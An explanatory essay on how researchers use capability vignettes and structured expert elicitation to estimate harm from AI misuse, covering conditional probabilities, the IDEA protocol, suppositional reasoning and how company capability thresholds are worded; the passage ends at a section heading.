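# Capability vignettes for expert estimates of harm from AI

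## What a capability vignette is and how it enters a risk estimate

A capability vignette is a short written description of what a hypothetical AI system can do. Researchers who study the risks of AI show such descriptions to domain experts, meaning specialists in a field where harm would occur, such as virology or network security. The experts suppose the description true and estimate how likely, or how large, some harm would then be. An invented vignette, with its question, might run:

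> In January 2028 an AI system goes on public sale. Given only the name of a company with about 500 employees, it breaks into that company's network without human help in four attempts out of ten. It nearly always fails against organisations that keep security staff on duty day and night. Suppose this is the most capable system that criminals can use during 2028. What is the probability that cyberattacks that year force at least 20 US hospitals to turn ambulances away for more than a day?

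The condition is everything the expert must take as given, here the system's abilities and its availability to criminals, and the outcome is the trouble at the hospitals. The expert doesn't need a view on whether such a system will exist in 2028 to answer. Researchers often write several vignettes in ascending order of ability, each describing a capability level that gets its own estimate. Researchers also call these descriptions capability scenarios, conditionals or thresholds, and "vignette" here covers all of them.

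### Why analysts ask experts

Actuaries can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but there is no comparable record of harm from advanced AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why. The catastrophes in question have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. When smaller incidents occur, the public registers of software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's part in them, even when other sources confirm it. It is also getting harder to observe what attackers would achieve without AI, because they are making it part of their ordinary work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes one partial exception, biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years at least puts an upper limit on the risk.

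Test results, by contrast, are plentiful. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. A good score indicates that a capability exists, but as Jackson and colleagues point out, it does not measure how likely anyone is to use that capability or what would follow. Someone still has to use the score to estimate harm. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that subjective expert assessment may be the best evidence available, but also argues that analysts can handle uncertainty in ways other than asking for probabilities.

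Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for drawing out experts' judgments and combining them into estimates with a stated uncertainty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to assess the risks of power plants. The experts still need some data, and Jackson and colleagues warn that those with nothing to calibrate on struggle to give informed judgments.

Suitable experts are also hard to find. The hospital question depends on both what AI systems will be able to do in 2028 and what hospital networks can withstand, and few people know both subjects well. Murray and colleagues expect the shortage to be worse in biology than in cybersecurity, because biology is further from AI. They also found that a single study of the kind they recommend can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work, which further reduces the number of experts available.

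### Sequential conditioning

Vignettes can get around the shortage by splitting the question in two, a method called sequential conditioning. AI specialists estimate how likely each capability level is, and domain experts estimate the harm given that level.

A capability vignette supplies the condition in a conditional probability. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B. Less formally, among all the ways 2028 could go in which criminals have the system in the vignette, it is the share in which the harm occurs. The condition can be unlikely. An expert might give the system a 2% chance of existing and still put the harm at 30% if it does. If the expert also factors in doubt about whether the system will exist and writes 0.6%, that is the probability that the system exists and the harm occurs, and an analyst who later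 multiplies it by 2% will count the same doubt twice.

To get an overall probability, the analyst weights each conditional answer by the chance of its level and adds up:

P(harm) = sum over levels k of P(level k) × P(harm | level k)

With invented numbers for three levels:

| Capability level | P(level), from AI specialists | P(harm given level), from domain experts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.10% |
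| Middle | 0.3 | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| High | 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.30% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.55% |

The high level has a one-in-five chance of occurring but accounts for more than half of the total. The split also makes the estimate easy to update. If AI progresses faster than expected and the specialists swap their weights for the low and high levels, to 0.2 and 0.5 respectively, the total rises to 0.94%, and the domain experts don't need to give new estimates.

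The sum works only if exactly one of the levels comes true. A vignette that describes a system able to do "at least" the middle level breaks this rule because it also includes the high level. With the numbers above, the correct estimate for such a vignette is 0.9% (0.45% divided by 0.5), whereas the table has 0.5%. Murray and colleagues guard against this overlap by asking experts to suppose that a given benchmark task is the hardest an AI system can solve, meaning it succeeds more than nine times in ten on that task and mostly fails or makes mistakes on anything harder.

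The same approach is used outside AI. SHELF, a general set of elicitation methods, includes a procedure in which experts first judge an "extension variable" with a few possible values and then judge the target quantity given each value. Here, the extension variable is capability level. Murray and colleagues also quote a different formula, from Wisakanto and colleagues, that multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability of misuse if it exists, and the probability of harm if somebody misuses it. This product counts only harm caused through use of the AI system, whereas the sum over capability levels counts all harm, including harm that would have happened anyway.

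Two panels' estimates cannot always be combined safely. *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference* (Leonelli, Barons and Smith, 2018) gives sufficient conditions for doing so when each panel reports only on its own field. In the paper's food-safety example, one panel estimates how often a foodstuff becomes poisonous, and the other estimates how often contamination gets past the checks. Both learn from the same 100 trials, but each sees only its own total, which is 50. Multiplying their estimates gives a 25% chance that poisonous food reaches the public. In the full results, the two events coincide in only 5 trials, so the better estimate is about 5%. The checks caught most of the poisonous food, which neither panel could tell from its own total.

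A properly conditional question avoids this trap because the second panel considers only the poisonous cases. The panels must also define the variables in the same way, and the vignette gives the AI specialists and the virologists a shared definition of "middle level". Each piece of evidence should affect only one panel's estimates. A well-documented AI-assisted attack would violate this requirement by informing the AI specialists about capability and the security experts about defences. Their answers would then be linked in a way that the sum does not account for.

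The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives one reason not to ask domain experts for the capability half of the estimate. Most participants in its 2025 survey expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but a model had done so by April 2025. However, the participants included skilled generalist forecasters as well as biologists, and the survey had no panel of AI specialists for comparison. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe held that meaningful estimates need people with both deep knowledge of the domain and a sufficient grasp of AI. Sequential conditioning does not fully answer this objection, because a virologist reading a vignette must still picture what the system would be like to use. It does reduce the AI knowledge the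 virologist needs, by an amount that depends on how well the vignette is written.

### Risk models, baselines and uplift

A catastrophe is often too large to estimate all at once, so a risk model breaks a path to harm into steps and quantities and gives each a value. For misuse of AI, Murray and colleagues use four factors: the number of people or groups who might attack, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. For example, if ten criminal groups each make four attempts a year, with a 5% success rate and $2 million of damage per success, the expected damage is $4 million a year. The success rate can itself be the product of the probabilities of several steps, each conditional on success in the earlier steps.

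That $4 million is the baseline, the estimate for a world without the AI capability or with AI too weak to help. Uplift is the change from the baseline when people have access to the AI system. If a vignette leads experts to raise the attempts to six and the success rate to 8%, expected damage becomes $9.6 million and the uplift is $5.6 million. Because experts estimate each factor separately given the vignette, an analyst can see whether the extra damage comes from better attacks or just more of them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the estimate finely has a drawback. Experts who judge narrow steps may each imagine a different mechanism, and the combined figure may then not describe any coherent attack.

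Studies define "baseline" differently. Murray and colleagues mean negligible or no use of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute means the unconditional forecast, which already allows for some AI progress. Its median expert's estimate of the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic rises from 0.3% on that baseline to 1.5%. The choice of baseline can make a large difference. If the low level in the three-level table represents AI too weak to help, harm at the high level is 7.5 times the no-help baseline of 0.2%, but only about 2.7 times the unconditional forecast of 0.55%.

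### The IDEA procedure

Murray and colleagues collect their estimates with a procedure called IDEA, for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for better biosecurity decisions, and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out its steps:

1. Investigate. Each expert studies the questions, clarifies their meaning and privately gives a first estimate.
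2. Discuss. The organisers show the group all the first estimates under codenames, and a facilitator gets the experts to compare reasoning and evidence.
3. Estimate. Each expert privately gives a second and final estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. Aggregate. An analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous language, test arguments and share evidence, rather than to reach consensus. Hemming and colleagues illustrate its effect with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a coral reef. All but one of the experts first estimated 0.50 or lower, but the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14. Hemming and colleagues recommend groups of 10 to 20, since accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12 people.

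For each answer, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the true value, in that order. Asking for the extremes first makes experts think about evidence in both directions before they settle on a best guess. The confidence figure must be between 50% and 100%, because an expert who gave less than 50% would be claiming that the true value is probably outside the range.

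Experts choose different confidence levels, so the analyst rescales every range to a common level. Say an expert gives a success rate of 20% to 50%, a best guess of 30%, and 60% confidence. To restate this at 80% confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, and the range becomes roughly 17% to 57%. Experts are still asked to name their own level because they were less overconfident when they did so in earlier experiments cited by Hemming and colleagues. The simplest way to combine the estimates is then to average the low values, the best guesses and the high values separately, although Hemming and colleagues mention newer studies in which this performed poorly against methods that first fit a probability distribution to each expert's estimates.

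The four-part answer suits quantities and rates. For a one-off event, such as the hospital scenario coming true in 2028, Hemming and colleagues drop the confidence question, because experts would have to say how sure they are of their own degree of belief.

Vignettes can anchor experts' estimates. Hemming and colleagues prefer to withhold background material until after the first round, because experts tend to anchor on any figure they have seen, even an irrelevant one. Murray and colleagues provide the whole risk model, including base rates and past cases, before the first estimate. Organisers could withhold the base rates but not the vignette, so experts see any number in it (the "four attempts out of ten" above, for instance) before they make an estimate. The workload also grows quickly. Ten factors at five capability levels make 50 questions and 200 separate figures per round, while Hemming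 and colleagues advise at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work.

### Where a vignette can mislead

Errors can come from the wording of the vignette, from the assumptions readers add to it, and from how readers turn what they imagine into a number. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot workshop that had all three problems. The wording did not specify whether the imagined AI system could solve a test task once or consistently. Participants had to ask how strong the victim's defences were and how skilled the criminals were, and several based their answers on slightly different assumptions. Some also felt pressure to raise their number with each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

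Conversion was hardest when the vignette was a test result. One group of experts thought the harder tasks were close to real attack work. The other group thought they were isolated puzzles that revealed little about such work, and gave much lower probabilities. Experts have to use judgment to bridge this inference gap, which is the distance between a test result and what it implies for real activity.

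The IDEA procedure protects against some of these problems better than others. Ambiguous wording tends to show up in discussion, because experts who understood a question differently give estimates whose differences need explaining. An assumption that every expert makes creates no such differences. The estimates agree, the range looks narrow, and the assumption remains in the final figure after averaging.

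## What experts must assume beyond the stated capability

Researchers can make a hidden assumption explicit by writing it into the vignette. But each added detail changes the question, and the effect depends on whether the detail is part of the outcome or the condition.

### Details in the outcome and details in the condition

Adding a detail to an outcome can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. If the hospital question also required the attacks to black out a city, only some of the possible versions of 2028 that satisfied the original question would still qualify. An expert who rates the more detailed outcome as more probable has made a conjunction error, which means judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone.

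Adding a detail to a vignette can raise or lower an expert's estimate of harm, because the expert then considers only futures in which that detail is true. Harm may well be more common in futures where anyone can download the system for free, and it is probably less common in futures where hospitals must test their own networks with the system. A higher estimate for a longer vignette is therefore not necessarily an error.

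The error comes when an analyst combines that answer with the wrong probability. Suppose the system is free to download in 20% of the futures in which it exists, and that the chance of harm is 10% in those futures and 1% in the others. The chance of harm given the capability alone is then

P(harm | capability) = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

If the vignette mentions the free download but the AI specialists estimated only how likely the capability is, the analyst will multiply their estimate by 10% instead of 2.8% and overstate the risk by a factor of 3.6. With a 30% chance that the capability exists, the analyst would get an overall risk of 3% instead of 0.84%. The specialists could instead estimate the chance that the capability exists and is free, which is 6%. Multiplying 6% by 10% gives 0.6%, the correct risk from futures in which the system is free. The other 0.24% comes from futures in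 which the capability exists but the system isn't free, and those futures need their own vignette.

If a detail makes harm more likely, experts' estimates can overstate the risk by at most one divided by the detail's share of cases. The detail here holds in 20% of cases, so the limit is a factor of five. Rarer details allow larger overstatements, and a vignette can describe a rare case without looking odd. For example, five independent details that each hold in 70% of cases hold together in only 17%. A detail that makes harm less likely leads to an understatement, which has no such limit. If the probability of harm were 1% with the detail and 10% without it, the overall probability would be 8.2%, and using 1% would understate it more than eightfold.

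### What a capability statement leaves open

Experts have to supply any details a vignette leaves out, so omitting them doesn't solve the problem. The hospital vignette's central claim is that an AI system can break into the network of a company with about 500 employees in four attempts out of ten. Given only that claim, two careful readers might fill in the rest as follows.

| Left open | One expert's assumption | Another expert's assumption |
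|---|---|---|
| Date | The system appears next year | It appears in ten years |
| Access | Anyone can download it | Only approved security firms can use it |
| Safeguards | Criminals easily get around them | The system refuses most criminal requests |
| Users' skill | Experienced ransomware gangs | Beginners |
| State of defences | Hospital networks as they are now | Networks that staff watch day and night |
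| Defenders' AI | Only attackers use the system | Hospitals use it first to find their own weak points |
| Other abilities | It can only break in | It can also run the rest of the attack |

These experts are answering different questions, so their estimates could differ widely even if they agreed on every fact. Suppose they differ only in the row on defenders' AI, and both believe the chance of harm is 12% if only attackers use the system and 2% if hospitals use it too. The expert who pictures the first situation answers 12%, and the one who pictures the second answers 2%. Their average, 7%, is right only if there is an even chance that hospitals will use the system. Neither expert estimated that chance, and the average implies it only because equal numbers of people on the panel happened to picture each situation.

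Organisers can either fix such an assumption in the vignette or ask each expert to average over the possibilities. Murray and colleagues fixed access in their pilot workshop on malware. They asked only for the probability that criminals would succeed given access to the AI system, leaving out the probability of getting access. Experts were to assume that the criminals had either got around the system's safeguards or obtained the model itself. Such an estimate must still be combined with the chance of access. In that study the criminals' chance of success without AI was 25%. If it were 50% with access, and the chance of access were 40% (both invented figures), the system would raise the overall success rate to 35%.

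In their later methodology, Murray and colleagues again specify "full access" but deliberately leave the system's other abilities unspecified. They encourage experts to infer what else a system could do if it could solve a given test task. This is sensible because a system that solves one hard task will usually be good at related ones. However, it also means that each expert imagines a somewhat different system.

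Assumptions about safeguards can matter as much as the capability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they were also asked to assume measures against misuse of the models and a law requiring DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. Two people who agreed with both medians would therefore give answers that differed by a factor of about three if only one of them assumed these measures were in place. An expert whose 1.25% already allows for some chance of these measures must think the risk without them is higher, at about 1.5% if that chance is 25%.

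*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, specifies what to assume about defences. The experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, once assuming business as usual and once assuming what the survey calls pragmatic mitigations. Under business as usual, they put the probability of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, at 10% or higher for 18 of the risks. With mitigations, only five remained above 10%. If the survey had not specified the policy response, the results would have been an unknown mixture of these two sets of answers.

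Even a date can be ambiguous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a chart caption refers to test results that AI systems "achieved" in the first quarter of 2026, but the caption to the same chart in the institute's online post refers to an evaluation "performed" in that quarter. Under the second wording, AI systems might have had the ability for a year or more before anyone tested them. Attackers would then have had more time to learn to use it, and defenders more time to prepare, before 2028, the year of the epidemic in the question.

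Experts may misjudge what users can do even when a vignette states who the users are. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes forecasts of a randomised trial run by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI systems. The median virologist expected 30% of the internet-only group to finish the three core tasks, but only 6.6% did. If virologists also overestimate what novices can do without AI when they read a vignette, they will overestimate the harm even if they understand the AI system perfectly.

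### Supposing a capability and learning of it

Even with every detail settled, the expert still has to imagine that the condition is true. In standard probability theory, this should give the same estimate as learning that it is true. An expert who says today that harm would be 5% likely given some capability should still say 5% on the day the capability arrives, provided they have learned nothing else relevant.

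*Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people reason this way. In the first experiment, 40 Princeton students saw decks of 20 cards, each showing an animal and a coloured square, at about half a second per card. Each student then drew a card face down. Half of the students were shown one part of the card, for example the animal, a dog, and estimated the probability that the square was green. The others saw neither part and were asked to suppose that the animal was a dog, then estimate the same probability. The estimates were off by an average of 9 percentage points among students who had learned the fact and 16 among those who had supposed it. With new decks and new students, the errors were 13 and 21 points.

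The third experiment is closer to a vignette because it concerned one-off events. Students estimated the probability that Bill Clinton had won, or lost, a particular swing state in the 1992 presidential election. One group first watched the experimenter look up another state where Clinton had the same result, a second group only supposed that result, and a third heard nothing about another state. The average estimates were 64% for the students who learned the result, 53% for those who supposed it and 51% for those who heard nothing, so supposing had almost no effect. The students who supposed the result were also no more accurate than if they had answered 50% every time.

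Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a "deficit of imagination". They ask readers what else they would believe if they learned that lions were roaming their neighbourhood. Few people could answer with confidence, and experts face a similar difficulty when a vignette describes an AI system far beyond current ones.

A larger experiment supports this explanation. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, told 450 online participants how many blue and orange balls each of two bags contained. A computer picked a bag and drew a ball from it, and the participants estimated the probability that it had picked each bag. Those who saw the ball's colour were off by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with about 11 for those who had to imagine one colour. When a colour should have shifted the odds by a factor of 4, participants shifted them by a factor of about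 2.9 if they saw it and 2.4 if they imagined it.

A third group in the experiment answered for both colours side by side. When the two colours were equally informative, this fully corrected the extra error from imagining, but it had no effect when one colour was more informative than the other. Asking experts to consider a world without the capability as well may therefore not correct this error in vignettes, because an expert would learn a great deal from the arrival of an unlikely capability and very little from its absence. The effect is also hard to foresee, as only one of the 38 academic economists that Aina and colleagues surveyed expected people to be less accurate when they answer in advance for both colours.

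Neither experiment tested experts in their own field, and cards and coloured balls are far from virology. Taken at face value, the results imply that experts who read a vignette change their estimates too little. But forecasts of biological risk don't clearly fit this pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimate rose fivefold when respondents supposed that AI had matched the top virologists. A model had done so by the time the institute surveyed a different group for the Active Site study, yet the median forecast for 2028 was again only 0.3%, even though the later question defined the outbreak more broadly. This gives no sign that the fivefold increase carried over once the condition was true, but it is weak evidence, because some respondents may not have known about the model's result and different people can disagree.

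The later survey also recorded how forecasters reacted to a real trial result. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the three core tasks, and 5.2% did. Parry and colleagues then surveyed 65 of the 77 forecasters again. After learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also gave a median estimate of 0.7% for a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. The two changes are not comparable, because one followed a disappointing result and the other an impressive one, and the forecasters had also seen each other's forecasts by the second survey. A direct test would record each expert's estimate for every possible result before a trial, then compare the estimate for the actual result with the one the same expert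 gives afterwards.

Even a perfect reasoner could fail that test, because when a new capability appears in the real world, experts also learn who built it, what it costs and what its first users did with it. Their revised estimates can reflect any of this.

### What a capability causes and what its arrival signals

A capability may cause only part of the harm linked to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's first survey asked experts to suppose that AI had, by early 2026, capabilities that most of them did not expect before 2030. Arrival that early would suggest that AI was progressing faster than they had thought, and that by 2028 criminals would have other, more dangerous systems as well. An expert could reasonably raise the risk estimate for that reason, even if the capability in the vignette were harmless. An expert could also lower the estimate, for instance if early arrival made governments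 more likely to act in time.

An expert who gives a vignette an evidential reading treats the capability as a fact about the world and revises every related belief. An expert who gives it a causal reading imagines adding the capability to the world and changes only what the capability itself would change. The grammar of the question can hint at which reading is intended. Eva, Shear and Fitelson distinguish indicative from subjunctive suppositions in *Four Approaches to Supposition*. "Suppose the system has gone on sale" is indicative and suggests the evidential reading, while "suppose the system were to go on sale" is subjunctive and suggests the causal one. Few readers will notice the difference unless the instructions explain it.

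The two readings can give very different numbers. Suppose an expert is unsure how fast AI is progressing and holds these (invented) beliefs:

| Pace of AI progress | Chance of this pace | Chance the capability exists by 2028 | Harm without it | Harm with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20% | 60% | 3% | 4% |
| Slow | 80% | 5% | 0.5% | 1% |

An expert who learns that the capability exists should raise the chance of fast progress from 20% to 75%, because progress is fast in most futures with the capability. This makes the probability of harm 3.25%. If the expert learns that the capability does not exist, the probability is 0.74%, a gap of about 2.5 percentage points. To estimate the capability's causal effect, the expert keeps the chance of fast progress at 20% in both cases. Harm then has a probability of 1.6% with the capability and 1.0% without it, a gap of 0.6 points. The other 1.9 points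 come from the change in the expert's estimate of how fast progress is.

The right reading depends on the purpose. An analyst who adds up harm over capability levels needs the evidential answer, because the sum is meant to cover everything that comes with each level. A government deciding whether to block a system's release needs the causal answer. Blocking the system in the example would lower the risk by at most 0.6 points and would not slow the rest of AI progress. Estimating uplift also requires the causal answer, because uplift is the change caused by access to the system. A study that uses the same answers for total risk and uplift will get one of them wrong unless the two readings happen to agree.

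Researchers have often left the choice to the expert. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 24 people about which events would most change their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. The researchers accepted both causes of danger and events that were only signs of it, and did not ask which was which. This suited their aim of finding informative warning signs, but their conditional forecasts cannot show what preventing an event would achieve. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* raises the same objection to using conditional forecasts to guide policy. A policymaker considering a pause in AI training wants to know what the pause would cause, but the usual conditional question measures correlation.

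### The weighted-average rule

The sum used in sequential conditioning also constrains a single expert's estimates. With only two cases, capability and no capability, it is

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(harm | capability) + P(no capability) × P(harm | no capability)

The unconditional forecast is a weighted average of the conditional ones, so it must lie between them. If the capability levels cover all the possibilities, an expert whose estimates for every level are above the unconditional forecast has broken this rule. Some participants in the malware pilot felt pressure to raise their estimates with each new task, which could easily lead to this error. The rule does not apply when the baseline is a world without AI, because that is one of the possibilities rather than their average, so the estimates for every level can be above it.

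The rule also limits how likely the expert can think the condition is. The second term of the sum cannot be negative, so the first term cannot be larger than the total, and

P(capability) ≤ P(harm) / P(harm | capability)

In the three-level example, the overall risk was 0.55% and the risk at the high level was 1.5%, so the high level could have a probability of at most 37%. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians of 0.3% and 1.5% would give a limit of 20%. If the expert also estimates the risk of harm without the capability, the probability can be calculated exactly. In the three-level example, the risk averages 0.3125% when the high level does not occur, so an overall risk of 0.55% requires the high level to have a probability of 20%, which is the probability that the AI specialists gave.

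Analysts can use this to check whether an expert took the vignette as intended by comparing the implied probability with the one the expert states. The check works only for one person's estimates made at the same time, because a group's medians may not satisfy the rule even if every member's estimates do. The check also assumes that the expert used the evidential reading. The expert who was unsure about the pace of progress puts the overall risk at 1.14% and the chance of the capability at 16%. If that expert gave the causal answers of 1.6% and 1.0%, the formula would imply a 23% chance of the capability, and the expert would look inconsistent despite having correctly answered a different question.

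## Ways of describing a level of AI capability

Every vignette has to state what the AI system can do, and researchers have done this in at least six ways. The choice determines how much the domain expert has to infer, and it affects whether anyone can later tell that the condition came true and how soon the vignette goes out of date.

| Form | What the domain expert must infer | Checking it later | How soon it dates |
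|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | How far the test tasks resemble real activity | Easy, if the vignette fixes the test conditions | Quickly, once systems approach full marks |
| Hardest task solved | Everything else the system can do | Easy, unless the system fails easier tasks | Quickly, once systems solve the hardest task |
| Comparison with specialists | Which of the specialists' abilities the system shares | Possible, if specialists take the same test | Slowly, unless specialists start to rely on AI |
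| Trial result | Whether criminals would gain as much as the volunteers | Clear but expensive | As newer systems replace the one in the trial |
| Role, such as a laboratory coach | Which parts of the job the system does, and how well | Hard, because observers can disagree | Slowly |
| Company threshold | What the company means by its adjectives | Usually depends on the company's own judgment | Whenever the company revises its policy |

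### Test scores and hardest tasks

A benchmark score depends on how the testers run the system, so it is less precise than it looks. Cybench is a set of 40 security exercises, with the difficulty of each measured by the fastest human team's time. Murray and colleagues report two studies that used it. In the first, by Cybench's creators, models working without guidance solved no exercise that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. In the second, the UK AI Security Institute gave models its own supporting software, and they became unreliable only on exercises above 32 minutes. Both studies tested GPT-4o, so a vignette about a system with a 30-minute limit would have fitted it under one set-up but not the other.

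OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties on AI risk, treats the result of a single round of testing as only a lower bound on a model's ability, because the model may perform better with improved supporting software. A vignette should therefore specify whether a score comes from a standard test or is the best anyone has obtained.

A test cannot distinguish a system that gets the maximum score from a more capable one. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. An expert can also infer much less from a high score if the system may have seen the answers. OpenAI was concerned that material from ExploitBench had got into Astra's training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently.

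An overall score also doesn't show which tasks the system solved. A system with half marks could have solved the easier half or a mix of easy and hard tasks. The hardest-task form, which Murray and colleagues used in their malware study, does show this, as long as tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI. They report that on Cybench a model rarely solves an exercise that takes people a long time if it fails the quicker ones. A system that solved the fifth task in a series but not the third would match none of the vignettes.

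### Comparisons with people

A virologist may never have seen a benchmark but knows what other virologists can do, so a comparison with specialists leaves them less to infer than a benchmark score does. However, "specialist" covers a wide range. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) cites estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and the access to materials needed for a biological attack. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns world-leading specialists in designing new weapons, and Anthropic puts their number in the hundreds. An expert who reads only that AI "matches a specialist" could have either group in mind.

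The comparison can also mislead because an AI system that matches a specialist on a test is not equivalent to an additional specialist. It may give excellent advice about an experiment but be unable to see what went wrong at the bench. However, thousands of people can consult it at once. The Forecasting Research Institute partly addressed this problem by naming the test on which AI had to match a team of virologists. Anyone could then check whether AI had met the condition, but experts still had to judge what success on the test would mean for laboratory work.

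Describing AI capability as a role gives experts a whole job to imagine. Righetti, who has estimated AI's effect on biological risk, uses the role of a laboratory coach. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". People who have worked with such an assistant know roughly what difference one makes. But a role involves many abilities, and readers may have different ones in mind. A human coach watches the pupil's hands, remembers last week's mistakes and interrupts before the next one. An AI system might answer every question perfectly but do none of this, and observers could disagree about whether it was a coach.

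Trial results show what people achieve with AI, which is closer to harm than what the system achieves alone. Murray and colleagues quote one such condition, that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The expert must still judge whether criminals would gain as much as student volunteers, and what else an attack would require.

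"A trial finds that AI helps novices" would be far too loose a condition. It would need to specify the participants, the task and the comparison group, as the early trials show. In a 2023 exercise that Peppin and colleagues review, three small groups of students used AI to plan a biological attack, but no group used the internet alone, so the exercise could not show what AI had added. Later studies by the research organisation RAND, with 45 participants, and by OpenAI, with 100, included an internet-only group and found no statistically significant uplift. All of these studies tested information and planning, and none required participants to make anything.

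A vignette that describes a 10-point rise in novices' success rate should also specify whether that is the true effect or the measured one. If 5% of novices succeed without AI and 15% with it, a trial needs about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Active Site's laboratory trial had 153 novices, or about 76 per group if split evenly. In a trial of that size, a measured rise of 10 points would be compatible with a true rise of about 1 to 19 points. An expert who treats the measured figure as exact is therefore assuming more certainty about the capability than the trial could provide.

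### Company thresholds as conditions

Leading AI companies publish descriptions of the capabilities at which they will strengthen their safeguards. These descriptions are convenient survey conditions because they already exist and the companies would be interested in the answers. The table gives the wording for biological and cyber capability from OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

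| Company | Biological capability | Cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the engineering of a biological threat on its own | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
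| Anthropic | Known types of weapon: can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. New types: can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift to "low to medium resourced actors", with "additional expected harm at severe scale" | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks", with the same scale of harm |

One way to test a word such as "meaningful" is to replace it with numbers and see how many a careful reader could accept. Suppose 2% of novices could complete some dangerous project without AI. One expert might call a rise to 3% meaningful because 50% more novices would succeed. Another expert might require a rise to 10%, and a third expert a rise to 30%. If harm is proportional to the number of novices who succeed, the experts' estimates of harm will differ by up to a factor of ten even if they agree about everything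 else.

"Significant" is worse because it also has a technical meaning. In statistics, a significant result is one that chance alone would rarely produce, which depends partly on the size of the trial. An uplift of half a percentage point could be significant in a huge trial, while an uplift of 10 points might not be in a small one. Murray and colleagues also object to using the word in predictions, because it makes them almost impossible to prove wrong. A forecast that damage will rise tenfold can be checked against the following years' figures.

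These words can also include the harm that experts are asked to estimate in the capability they are told to assume. OpenAI chooses its thresholds to mark capabilities that would bring a "meaningful increase in risk of severe harm", so an expert who knows this can conclude that the risk has risen without thinking about biology. Google DeepMind defines the capability by the harm. If "severe scale" meant 1,000 expected deaths a year, an expert told to assume this capability would have to answer at least 1,000. The definition suits a company that has already analysed the paths to harm and wants to know when to act, but experts given it in a survey would be repeating the company's conclusion.

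OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold does better on this test because it describes what the system does. Its High threshold is harder to interpret. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and points out that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI rewords the same threshold as "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", which adds the word "substantial" and a type of user. Experts who read different versions could reasonably give different estimates.

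The three companies also measure uplift from different baselines. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's threshold on new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI. A virologist in 2026 may find it hard to remember what each of these was like.

Definitions can help. For example, in footnotes to its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic explains that a "well-resourced team" might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and that the weapons could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. But what counts as a functional substitute for a specialist is still open to interpretation.

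### Deciding whether a threshold has been reached

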